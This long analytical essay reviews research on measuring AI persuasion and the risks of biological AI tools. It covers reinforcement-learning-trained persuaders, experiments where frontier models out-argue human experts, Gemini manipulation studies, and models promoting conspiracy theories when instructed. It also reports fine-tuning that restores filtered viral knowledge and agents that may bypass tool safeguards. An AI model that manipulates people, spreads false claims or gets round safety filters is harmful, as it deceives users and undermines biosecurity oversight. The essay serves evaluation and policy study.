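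### Replacing GPT-4o with a smaller model

If a small reward model worked as well as GPT-4o, the whole system could consist of weak models. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, which is half the size of the small Llama. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The rewards came from two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. One copy played the listener, with a hidden psychological profile such as an entrenched belief or a dislike of being pushed. The other judged the persuader's strategy.

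After every turn, the researchers' program asked the listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was now more open to the proposal. It asked them in a separate copy of the conversation, so the persuader never saw the answers. For each question, the program subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", then averaged the three results. The persuader's reward for the turn was half the change in that average. For example, if the average rose from −0.6 to 0.2, the reward was 0.4. At the end, the persuader received a further reward if the listener agreed and a penalty if it refused.

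The trained model obtained full agreement in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of five models not trained for the task. If conditional agreement also counts, the gap narrows to 73.3% against 61.6%. The small model reached only 35.8% full agreement when trained without the turn-by-turn reward. The skill also carried over to listeners not used in training, with full agreement in 75% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison models had only a prompt, while the small model had trained on 1,800 similar scenarios.

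Here the skill is in the small model's own parameters, and no frontier model judged its replies. The weakness is that every listener was a language model. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), which has the same limitation, reports that a three-billion-parameter Llama model became more persuasive by training against an eight-billion-parameter listener, though it remained much less persuasive than frontier models.

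Simulated listeners can be poor predictors of how people will react. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), models were asked to predict how readers would rate a claim after seeing an argument for it. They predicted a rise however weak the argument was, until the researchers added to the prompt that ratings could also fall. Predicting persuasion is also hard for models built for the purpose. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026), researchers trained three predictors for conversations about giving to charity. The predictors of donation size and changes of mind beat chance, but the predictor of whether the person would agree to donate did not.

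In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions. Fine-tuning a Llama model with eight billion parameters on persuasive arguments increased its effect on opinion by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with the same model before fine-tuning. This conflicts with the British experiments, in which fine-tuning produced no clear gain. I would not put much weight on the result yet, because the researchers did not register their analysis in advance and because texts by GPT-4 had no more effect than neutral ones. That is odd, since a single message from GPT-4o moved British participants by 6 points.

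Small models have trained a small persuader, but only to persuade other models. Liu and colleagues leave open whether it would also persuade people.

### Training compared with size

The British data also let us compare making a model bigger with training it differently. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a straight line to the effects of 17 models against the logarithm of the computing power used in their initial training. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

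The two versions of GPT-4o differed by much more, with the March 2025 version 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one. They are thought to be the same size, and they differ in their post-training, the work a developer does on a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. Since a tenfold increase in computing power added 1.59 points, the change in post-training had the same effect as about 2.2 tenfold increases, or roughly 160 times as much computing power.

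That factor is very rough. The interval for the slope puts it anywhere from about 40 to about 1,900. The 3.50-point difference also averages over conversations with and without a reward model. Without one, the difference is 3.15 points, which lowers the factor to just under 100. For models post-trained by their own developers, the slope was only 0.32 and its interval included zero, so size hardly predicted persuasiveness among commercial models.

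OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, and nothing in the study suggests that the company was trying to make GPT-4o more persuasive. If training compute determined when models were tested, the two versions would count as practically the same model, although one was over a third more persuasive than the other. Finch's case was similar, except that GPT-4o was a frontier model. The study did not measure whether the March version had improved at other things, so the jump in persuasion may have been part of a general improvement.

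### More facts, more of them false

The researchers also randomly assigned the AI one of eight strategy instructions in every persuasive conversation. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which produced an average effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out the person's own views before arguing both did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the AI information about the person added only 0.43 points on average.

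PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes a separate experiment in which neither personalised messages nor interactive chats beat one generic message. Every version used the same facts and claims, which may explain the apparent conflict with the British finding that conversation works better than a single text. If conversation persuades mainly because it gives the AI room for more facts, its advantage should disappear when every version contains the same ones.

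Across the eight strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional factual claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Selection by the reward model led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at that rate would add about 0.35 points. The actual gain was 2.32 points, so the reward model must also have selected for something else in the replies.

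About 81% of claims across all the experiments were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selection lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. The researchers measured an effect of 15.9 points for the combinations of model, prompt and training that they expected to be most persuasive, and nearly 30% of the claims those combinations produced were inaccurate.

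The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 405B to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Still, a model can evidently persuade people without getting its facts right. The small Llama made about the same share of false claims as GPT-4.5 did in the second experiment, more than 30%. Unreliable knowledge would lower a model's scores on most of the benchmarks in a general index, but it need not stop the model from changing people's minds.

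All of these figures come from paid survey participants, who talked to the AI for nine minutes on average. It is unclear how many people would sit through a dense political argument with a chatbot in ordinary life.

### How much a small specialist must already know

Researchers in other fields have trained fairly small models to match much larger ones, but they usually started with a model that was already competent. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to write better research plans. Its scores, assigned by three frontier models, rose by 10 to 15% and matched those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model from xAI, but stayed well below GPT-5-Thinking's. The improvement was enough to match Grok only because the untrained model already scored close to it.

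A version trained on medical research plans also improved by 15% at planning machine-learning research. This transfer is mildly reassuring, and it fits Epoch's "deep" explanation better than its "contingent" one.

Specialised training can also make a small model better than its teacher at some tasks. In *Learn from Weaknesses* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter agent that operates desktop software was trained on corrections based on its own mistakes. Its average score over eight kinds of software rose from 50.7 to 62.2. In three programs, including the image editor Gimp, it scored higher than the 32-billion-parameter model that had guided its training. That teacher was not a frontier model, and the agent already had some skill at operating software before the extra training.

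Some small models can't be improved this way. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) used a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters, partly because it was already good enough at physics to build on. The researchers also tried a Qwen model with four billion parameters, but had trouble improving it beyond its starting level. They suspected that it was too small, and already too finely tuned, to specialise without losing some of its general reasoning.

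Liu and colleagues had no such trouble teaching persuasion to a closely related Qwen model of the same size. Persuasion may demand less, since one wrong step ruins a physics calculation while a listener may accept an argument with several errors. Or the simulated listeners may have been easy to persuade. Persuasion presumably has a lower limit too. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model had almost no effect on people, and using a reward model to choose among twelve replies doesn't help much if they are all bad.

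## Specialised biological models

Models trained only on protein or DNA sequences are the clearest case of strong narrow ability with almost no general ability. They cannot read a sentence, but they can find patterns in those sequences that no biologist could find by eye.

### What goes in and what comes out

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each of its building blocks, which come in twenty common kinds. They write DNA the same way, with four letters. Developers train a sequence model on these strings much as they train chatbots on text. The model predicts hidden letters, and training adjusts its parameters until it predicts them well.

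A user enters all or part of a sequence, and depending on the model, the output may be a score for how natural the sequence looks, a prediction of the molecule's shape, an estimate of the effect of changing one letter, or a new sequence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives several examples. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. ESM3, a protein model, designed a working fluorescent protein that matches the nearest known one in only 58% of its letters. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designs proteins that bind to a chosen target 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier design methods. This compares AlphaProteo with other software, not with people.

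None of these models could take the tests in a general capability index, so nobody can find the dangerous ones by looking for large residuals.

Researchers use biological models to develop vaccines and drugs. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead judges that most of these models pose limited risks. The concern is the minority that could help someone make a pathogen deadlier or more transmissible.

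### Why a chatbot test cannot be run on them

In a typical chatbot test, an evaluator asks in ordinary language for help with a harmful task, then checks how good the answer is or whether the model refuses. A sequence model can neither process such a request nor refuse it. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist could enter the same string of letters and get the same result, and Chan and colleagues point out that refusal training relies on a model being able to represent what the user intends.

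Rewriting the test for sequences would still leave the problem of checking the answers. Halstead notes that chatbot tests mostly measure whether a novice could obtain knowledge that experts already have, so the testers know the right answers. Testers of a design tool would want to know whether it can produce something new and dangerous. Confirming that could mean making what the tool designed, which would be expensive and might cause the harm the test was supposed to prevent.

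Halstead proposes instead that governments regularly review the published literature for evidence of dangerous capabilities in existing tools. Such a review creates no new knowledge about weapons, but it can only find capabilities that someone has already written about.

### The Global Risk Index

A large survey of biological tools appeared in September 2025. Toby Webster and colleagues at RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called it the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, outlines the method:

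1. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties.
2. They searched for tools in these categories and found 1,131. (Chan and colleagues give the number as 1,107.)
3. They narrowed these down to 57 of the most advanced.
4. They assessed each of the 57 for capabilities relevant to misuse, and for how mature and how available it was.
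5. They combined the assessments into one score, which placed the tool in one of three bands.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they warrant case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools had functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

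Zakaria presents the Index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, and a Red rating does not mean that anyone has made the tool do something dangerous. The researchers deliberately picked the most advanced tools, so the 23% found to be of high concern can't be generalised to all biological tools.

The researchers also did not name the 57 tools. In the hackathon paper *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a precaution against misuse. The precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking a rating or finding out whether the Index covers a particular tool. To study protein engineering, the category with the most tools in need of immediate action, Manlangit and colleagues had to compile their own list from Epoch AI's databases. Epoch's general database contained only the original version of RFdiffusion,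 a family of protein design tools, so a regulator who relied on it would have missed the later versions listed in Epoch's specialised database.

### How many are open, and how few have safeguards

The finding that most of the dangerous biological tools are open source comes from the Index. People often cite it alongside the figure that only 3% of biological tools have safeguards, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes that figure to a separate study of 375 tools.

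Of all 57 tools in the Index, 47 had at least one open-source component, and eight of the 13 rated Red (61.5%) were fully open source. Availability was part of the score, so open tools were more likely to be rated Red. More tellingly, Chan and colleagues report that the Index found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how easy it was to obtain, so developers were apparently not holding back the riskier tools.

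The safeguards figure probably comes from Epoch AI. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov reported that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had any safeguards, such as filtered training data or limits on access, and that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* repeats its earlier analysis on a larger scale, covering 1,196 models released since September 2024. Of these, 3.2% had documented safeguards. More than half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models, which Epoch included because they can also help with biology. Among the remaining models, 1.4%, or about 17, had documented safeguards.

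Testing before release was just as rare. Only 2.3% of the developers reported checking whether their model could perform a risky task, and 68% of the models they checked were frontier language models. They checked only about nine others in a field of more than a thousand, and Evo 2 was one of the few specialised models among them. Many of the untested models do work that seems harmless, and some developers may have run tests without reporting them. Even so, a specialised model with a harmful ability would very probably have been released without a test for it.

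Epoch AI also found that 23% of the models had open weights, meaning that anyone could download their parameters. Once a developer releases the parameters, it can no longer monitor users or withdraw access. Keeping them private gives less protection than it would for a frontier chatbot, because 46% of developers shared their training data and most biological models are small enough to retrain fairly cheaply.

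### Whether computing power predicts risk

The computing power used to train a language model is a reasonable guide to its general ability, so some laws use it to decide which models must be tested. Biological models are trained with far less. According to Epoch AI, their reported training runs range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and the largest are about a hundredth the size of frontier training runs. A threshold designed for frontier chatbots would therefore miss all of these biological models.

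A lower trigger would help only if the biological models that used more computing power were also more dangerous. Halstead expects this link to be weaker than it is for language models, because biological tools vary so much in what they do. Epoch AI thinks that the amount and quality of data limit progress more than computing power does, and that computing power might matter even less for abilities related to misuse. In a separate analysis, Epoch found that the top general-purpose protein language models use about ten times as much computing power as their specialised counterparts. A trigger set between the two groups would pick out the general-purpose models, whether or not they were riskier.

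On present evidence, computing power is a poor guide to which biological models are risky, though this is expert judgement rather than a measured correlation. RAND Europe could come closer to measuring that correlation by matching its 57 ratings to training compute, but Epoch has compute estimates for only a small share of biological models.

### Keeping the list up to date

Most of the 57 tools had come out within 18 months of the research, so any fixed list soon goes out of date. RAND is building the Risk Index Observatory (RIO) to track new tools continuously. RIO will eventually search the web for them automatically, and a language model trained for the field will process their technical descriptions and help sort them for expert review. RAND will publish summaries on a website and share the detailed assessments with trusted government users.

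RAND also plans a calculator for developers. They will enter their model's characteristics and release plan, and receive a risk estimate and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate.

RIO should shorten the time between a tool's release and its first expert review. But the initial sorting depends on technical descriptions, and developers cannot describe an ability that nobody has noticed. A tool with an unexpected skill could therefore be sorted as harmless and never reach the experts.

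### Leaving dangerous data out

One safeguard for biological models is to leave dangerous sequences out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and at first the model made poor predictions about them. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this protection survives when someone downloads a model and trains it further.

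Their test, BioRiskEval, measures three abilities:

- **Sequence modelling** is how well the model predicts the genetic sequences of viruses.
- **Mutational effect prediction** is how well it predicts what changes to a virus will do.
- **Virulence prediction** is how well it predicts the severity of the harm a virus causes.

In BioRiskEval, evaluators compare the model's predictions with existing data, so they avoid the danger that worried Halstead because they do not have to create a new virus. The evaluation measures knowledge useful for designing a pathogen, but it does not test whether anyone could use the model to design one that works.

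Wei and colleagues found that further training could quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases. The improvement extended to close relatives of the viruses used in that training, but was weaker for more distant ones. The original model also contained some useful information, even though its own predictions were poor. They concluded that filtering data is not enough by itself. The recovered ability may still be limited. Chan and colleagues describe another study in which researchers got round Evo 2's filter, and call the resulting ability modest.

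Evo 2's low initial scores therefore support Barnett and Thiergart's warning that a test gives only a lower bound on ability. For an open-weight model, the relevant score is the one it could reach after a determined user trained it further, so some evaluators fine-tune models before testing them. Wei and colleagues note that filtering has sometimes held up better in language models, so their result may not apply to chatbots.

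### A general agent with a specialised tool

Most biological tools are hard to use because the user has to choose the right one, prepare the input, often write some code and then interpret the output. An AI agent, meaning a general model that can plan and carry out work with other software, could do much of this for them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, published in July 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers the use of agents with these tools.

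The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers should assess agents and tools together, because the combination may be able to do things that neither appears able to do alone. For example, evaluators might find that an agent cannot design proteins by itself, and that novices given a design tool can't get it to run. Both results would be reassuring, yet a novice with both the agent and the tool might succeed. Similarly, testing the small Llama in the British persuasion experiments without its reward model would have missed a third of its effect.

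The Forum distinguishes between giving more people access to existing capabilities and enabling experts to do things that were previously impractical. The evidence so far mostly concerns access. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven agents for RAND and found that they could select biological tools and begin to use them. The paper recommends testing the agents' design abilities next. Chan and colleagues report that, in harmless work, Anthropic's Claude has designed new binding proteins autonomously and that experiments confirmed the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, expects people to send biological questions to agents that then use a set of narrow tools.

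An agent can thus supply the supporting abilities that Morris and colleagues argue a narrow model lacks. A better agent can also make an unchanged tool more dangerous, so a tool's rating from 2025 may be too low by 2027.

Testing every combination would be a lot of work. Seven agents and 57 tools make 399 pairs, and an agent may use several tools in sequence. Starting with the 13 Red tools would reduce the first set of tests to 91 pairs.

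Safeguards built into the tools may not help much, because experiments cited by the Forum suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. The Forum recommends that developers of frontier agents monitor how their agents use biological tools, but developers cannot monitor someone who runs an open-weight agent on a private computer.

### Expertise, laboratories and materials

Turning a dangerous biological design into a weapon is still difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experts who argue that novices would struggle to acquire equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. Researchers have made complete viruses from AI designs, but these viruses infect bacteria.

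Experiments with novices also suggest that AI helps more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which language models from mid-2025 did not significantly help participants complete laboratory tasks, although those with a model made slightly more progress on intermediate steps. In another study, of computer-based tasks only, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

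Others reply that these obstacles are shrinking. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers them still important but weaker than before, partly because some suppliers do not screen orders. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis arguing that hands-on knowledge is less of a barrier than people assume. The language models in the laboratory study are also now more than a year old.

The stronger reply is that skilled people might also misuse a biological tool. Halstead estimates that thousands of people can already make viruses from scratch without AI. They already have the laboratory skill, and a specialised model could extend what they can make. The studies of novices using chatbots provide little evidence about this group. A better test would give trained biologists a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, and compare those with the specialised tools to those without.

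## Persuasion tested against human experts

Researchers can test persuasion directly by having a model and human experts each try to change volunteers' minds, whereas nobody can safely build a pathogen to check whether a model's design works. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports four experiments comparing models with humans, run between October 2025 and May 2026. Several of the researchers had also worked on the British experiments with the small Llama. They registered their main analyses in advance and collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Frontier models were more persuasive than every group of humans they faced, but the experiments covered only typed conversations with paid volunteers.

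### How the contest worked

In the first three experiments, participants answered three questions, on scales from 0 to 100, about how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions. They then had a text conversation of two to ten turns with a randomly assigned AI model or human persuader, without being told which. Afterwards they answered the questions again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against this group, as in the earlier British experiments. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

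The AI persuaders were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o. The researchers describe all six as frontier models, so the study did not test any weak models. They told the models to argue with facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best before.

The human persuaders came from four groups. The random laypeople were ordinary online survey workers. The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 such workers in a three-week persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international debating competition, and four were world champions. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had a median experience of about 10,000 conversations.

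The researchers tried hard to give the experts a fair chance. The debaters chose the ten policy positions by vote. In each expert group, the four most persuasive people won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Debaters and selected laypeople also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so a debater who matched the AI would have earned £15. The average bonus was about £8.50.

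| Human persuaders | People | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Positions sent 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice, 4 days' notice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

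Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

A group average can hide a few very persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The most persuasive person, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, below the frontier AI models' average of 13.9. The researchers note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better, and so might friends or doctors, whom people already trust.

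The human experts also differed surprisingly little from one another. Canvassers who had held thousands of conversations did about as well as the best amateurs, and the standard deviation in ability within a typical group was only about 0.7 points. Whatever makes some people exceptionally persuasive in person may have little effect in a typed conversation with a stranger.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

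In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap from both sides. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their place. They could also see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person.

Coaching raised the debaters' effect by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. The 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it uses the AI's results from the first experiment only, not the pooled results from all three.

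Making the AI's replies slower and shorter had a much larger effect. In the first experiment, debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and started almost at once. The researchers then made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about 55 words. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

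When limited to human speed and length, frontier models argue about as well as world-class debaters who have had weeks to prepare. They outperform those debaters when they can write five times as much with no delay. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it does not show which matters more.

The chat interface also limited the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI, and persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. A campaign worker who could paste from a file of prepared answers might close some of the gap.

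### A skill that depends on volume

The researchers think the AI won by supplying more information. An automated system counted about 37 factual claims per conversation from the AI at full speed and about 12 from the slowed AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI was slow, their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned were about 12 points lower, but their ratings of how well it understood them were only about 7 points lower.

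However, the number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. After coaching, debaters made between four and five claims per conversation, about 1.6 (54%) more than before. The slowed AI made more than twice as many as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Their total word counts were closer, at very roughly 350 per conversation for the slowed AI and 280 for the debaters, so length fits the tie better. But when the researchers compared the two measures directly, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

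Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The human persuaders gained nothing from a more personal style. They said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening in 71% of their conversations, and the AI's lead in those conversations was 6.0 points.

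These findings bear on weak models because a small model can write 300 words as quickly as a large one, and factual errors would apparently barely reduce its persuasiveness. If volume is worth 4.2 points to a weak model, as it was to the frontier models, then a model that was only as persuasive as a random layperson at human speed, at 4.7 points, would reach 8.9 at full speed and slightly outperform the elite debaters.

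This conjecture may be wrong, because a weak model may run out of relevant things to say. The smallest Qwen in the earlier British experiments could presumably write quickly, but it hardly changed anyone's views. The small Llama's 9 points, achieved with GPT-4o choosing its replies, can't be compared directly with the debaters' 8.3, because the two studies used different policy positions, participants and questions. Entering a small model in the same contest as the debaters would settle the matter at modest cost, since the human results already exist.

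### Small donations and fading opinions

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, which had raised money for the charity for seven years. The researchers told Claude to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference is 14.7 pence, with a 95% interval of 11.3 to 18.1. The researchers describe Claude as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but that ratio is much less certain than the difference because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

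Participants could easily give away a pound they had only just received, whereas donors to AppcoUK's real campaigns gave their own money. Those campaigns raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the experiment's summary overstates the result because decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real donations. The researchers accept that the stakes were low and list larger or recurring gifts as a question for future work. The canvassers also had to type, though they had presumably spent most of their working lives persuading people by talking.

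In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. The researchers also offered participants in the donation experiment another £1 bonus after about four and a half months. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

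This fading matters less for fraud than for policy advocacy. A fraudster needs the victim to stay convinced only until the money has moved, while an advocate needs opinions to last until people vote or write to their representatives.

### Manipulation in politics, finance and health

Many of the harms people worry about from persuasion involve manipulation rather than honest argument. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. At Google DeepMind, they ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

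The set-up was similar in every study:

1. Participants gave an initial opinion from 0 to 100. They might rate a policy, divide an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or choose between two invented food supplements.
2. A third of them read cards that favoured one side. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of steering them to one side.
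3. For half of the Gemini group, the instructions told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. For the other half, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive.
4. Participants gave a final opinion, then decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking part of their bonus.

The comparison group read cards instead of talking to a person, so these studies can't show whether Gemini is better at manipulation than a human. The results are odds ratios. If 20% of the people who read cards switched sides and 33% of the people who talked to Gemini did, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.49, and the odds ratio would be about 2.

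Gemini's success depended heavily on the subject. In finance, it beat the cards at strengthening opinions, reversing them and getting people to stake money. On public policy, it changed opinions and won petition signatures but had no clear effect on donations. In health, it reversed more opinions than the cards only when its instructions called for manipulation. Without such instructions, it was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions people already held. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results in any one of the three subjects do not strongly predict results in the others.

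The tests may explain part of that difference. The cards were unusually persuasive in health, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, so Gemini faced a harder comparison there. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, which the researchers think may be due to its built-in caution about medical topics. If so, the weak result would reflect Google's restrictions on the model as much as any lack of skill.

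Results also differed significantly by country in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US. Indian participants were more willing to commit to action on health and public policy, but their existing opinions strengthened less.

The researchers also measured how often Gemini used manipulative techniques. In the policy studies, another language model checked each of Gemini's replies for eight techniques, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for them, and in 8.8% when they did not. Yet Gemini changed opinions on public policy about equally often with and without those instructions. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed than others, while those that disparaged another group or made people doubt their surroundings were more likely to. These are only correlations,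 and a model may appeal to guilt because a conversation is already going badly.

An evaluator who counted manipulative replies would therefore get a poor estimate of how many people the model could manipulate. A model might also change many minds through ordinary argument while rarely using any of the eight techniques.

### What a single persuasion score leaves out

If a model's success at persuading people about finance is a poor predictor of its success on health, persuasion is more like a set of skills than a single one, and averaging across subjects can hide an isolated skill. Suppose that Finch, the invented sales model, scores 85 on money, 32 on politics and 30 on health, for an average of 49. Models of its general ability score about 30, so its residual is 55 points on money, the dangerous subject, but only 19 overall. An evaluator who tested only politics, the usual choice in persuasion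 research, would find a residual of 2.

The test format can change a persuasion score as much as the model does. The frontier models lost about a third of their effect in the contest when the researchers shortened and slowed their replies. A developer who tests a model with 50-word replies and later lets it write 300 words could make it much more persuasive without retraining it. A persuasion score therefore means little without the subject, the country, the length and speed of the replies, the comparison group and the time between the conversation and the final question.

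### Ability and willingness

A model may also be able to persuade people but refuse to. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) examined both the ability and the refusal in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Several of them work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it.

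Most of the frontier models argued for the conspiracy when told to, despite their standard safeguards, and substantially raised belief in it. But GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. The researchers found no consistent sign that truth had an advantage, since the models moved average belief a long way in either direction. People trusted AI more after a conversation that promoted the conspiracy than after one that debunked it.

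An evaluator who looked only at changes in belief would have recorded GPT-5.2 as a very weak promoter of conspiracies. That would fairly describe its behavior with safeguards in place, but it would not measure its ability. The distinction matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can often remove a model's tendency to refuse by training it further. Evaluators also can't infer anything from one company's frontier model's refusal rate about a small specialist like Finch, whose developer wants it to close sales and has no reason to teach it to decline.

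Costello and colleagues found a second safeguard that worked. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. Accuracy made little difference in the contest against human experts, though, probably because there are plenty of true facts on either side of an ordinary policy question and far fewer that support a false conspiracy theory.

Two other results suggest that the damage was limited. A later correction reversed the effect of the conversations that promoted a conspiracy. Those conversations also had little influence on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while the debunking conversations had a large positive influence.

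### Why laboratory results may not carry over

Tadepalli looked for effects of AI persuasion on elections and found almost none, though one might expect some if frontier models can out-argue world champions. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterm elections, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

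Election results are a crude measure of AI persuasion, because many things move polls and an AI-generated advertisement is not a conversation. Using chatbots to exchange text messages with voters is closer to what the experiments tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes bots that can hold thousands of conversations a day, working from material the campaign has approved. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in political texting expect the bots to transform campaigns, while others regard political texts as an annoyance that AI will not improve.

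Tadepalli cites one campaign's figures from the CBS News report. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to the chatbot, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 10,000 voters targeted, that is 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations. If all 170 people moved by 12.9 points, the frontier models' average effect in the contest, average opinion among the 10,000 would shift by about 0.2 points, too little for any poll to detect. So the absence of election effects is what we should expect even if the models are superhuman persuaders, as long as hardly anyone talks to them.

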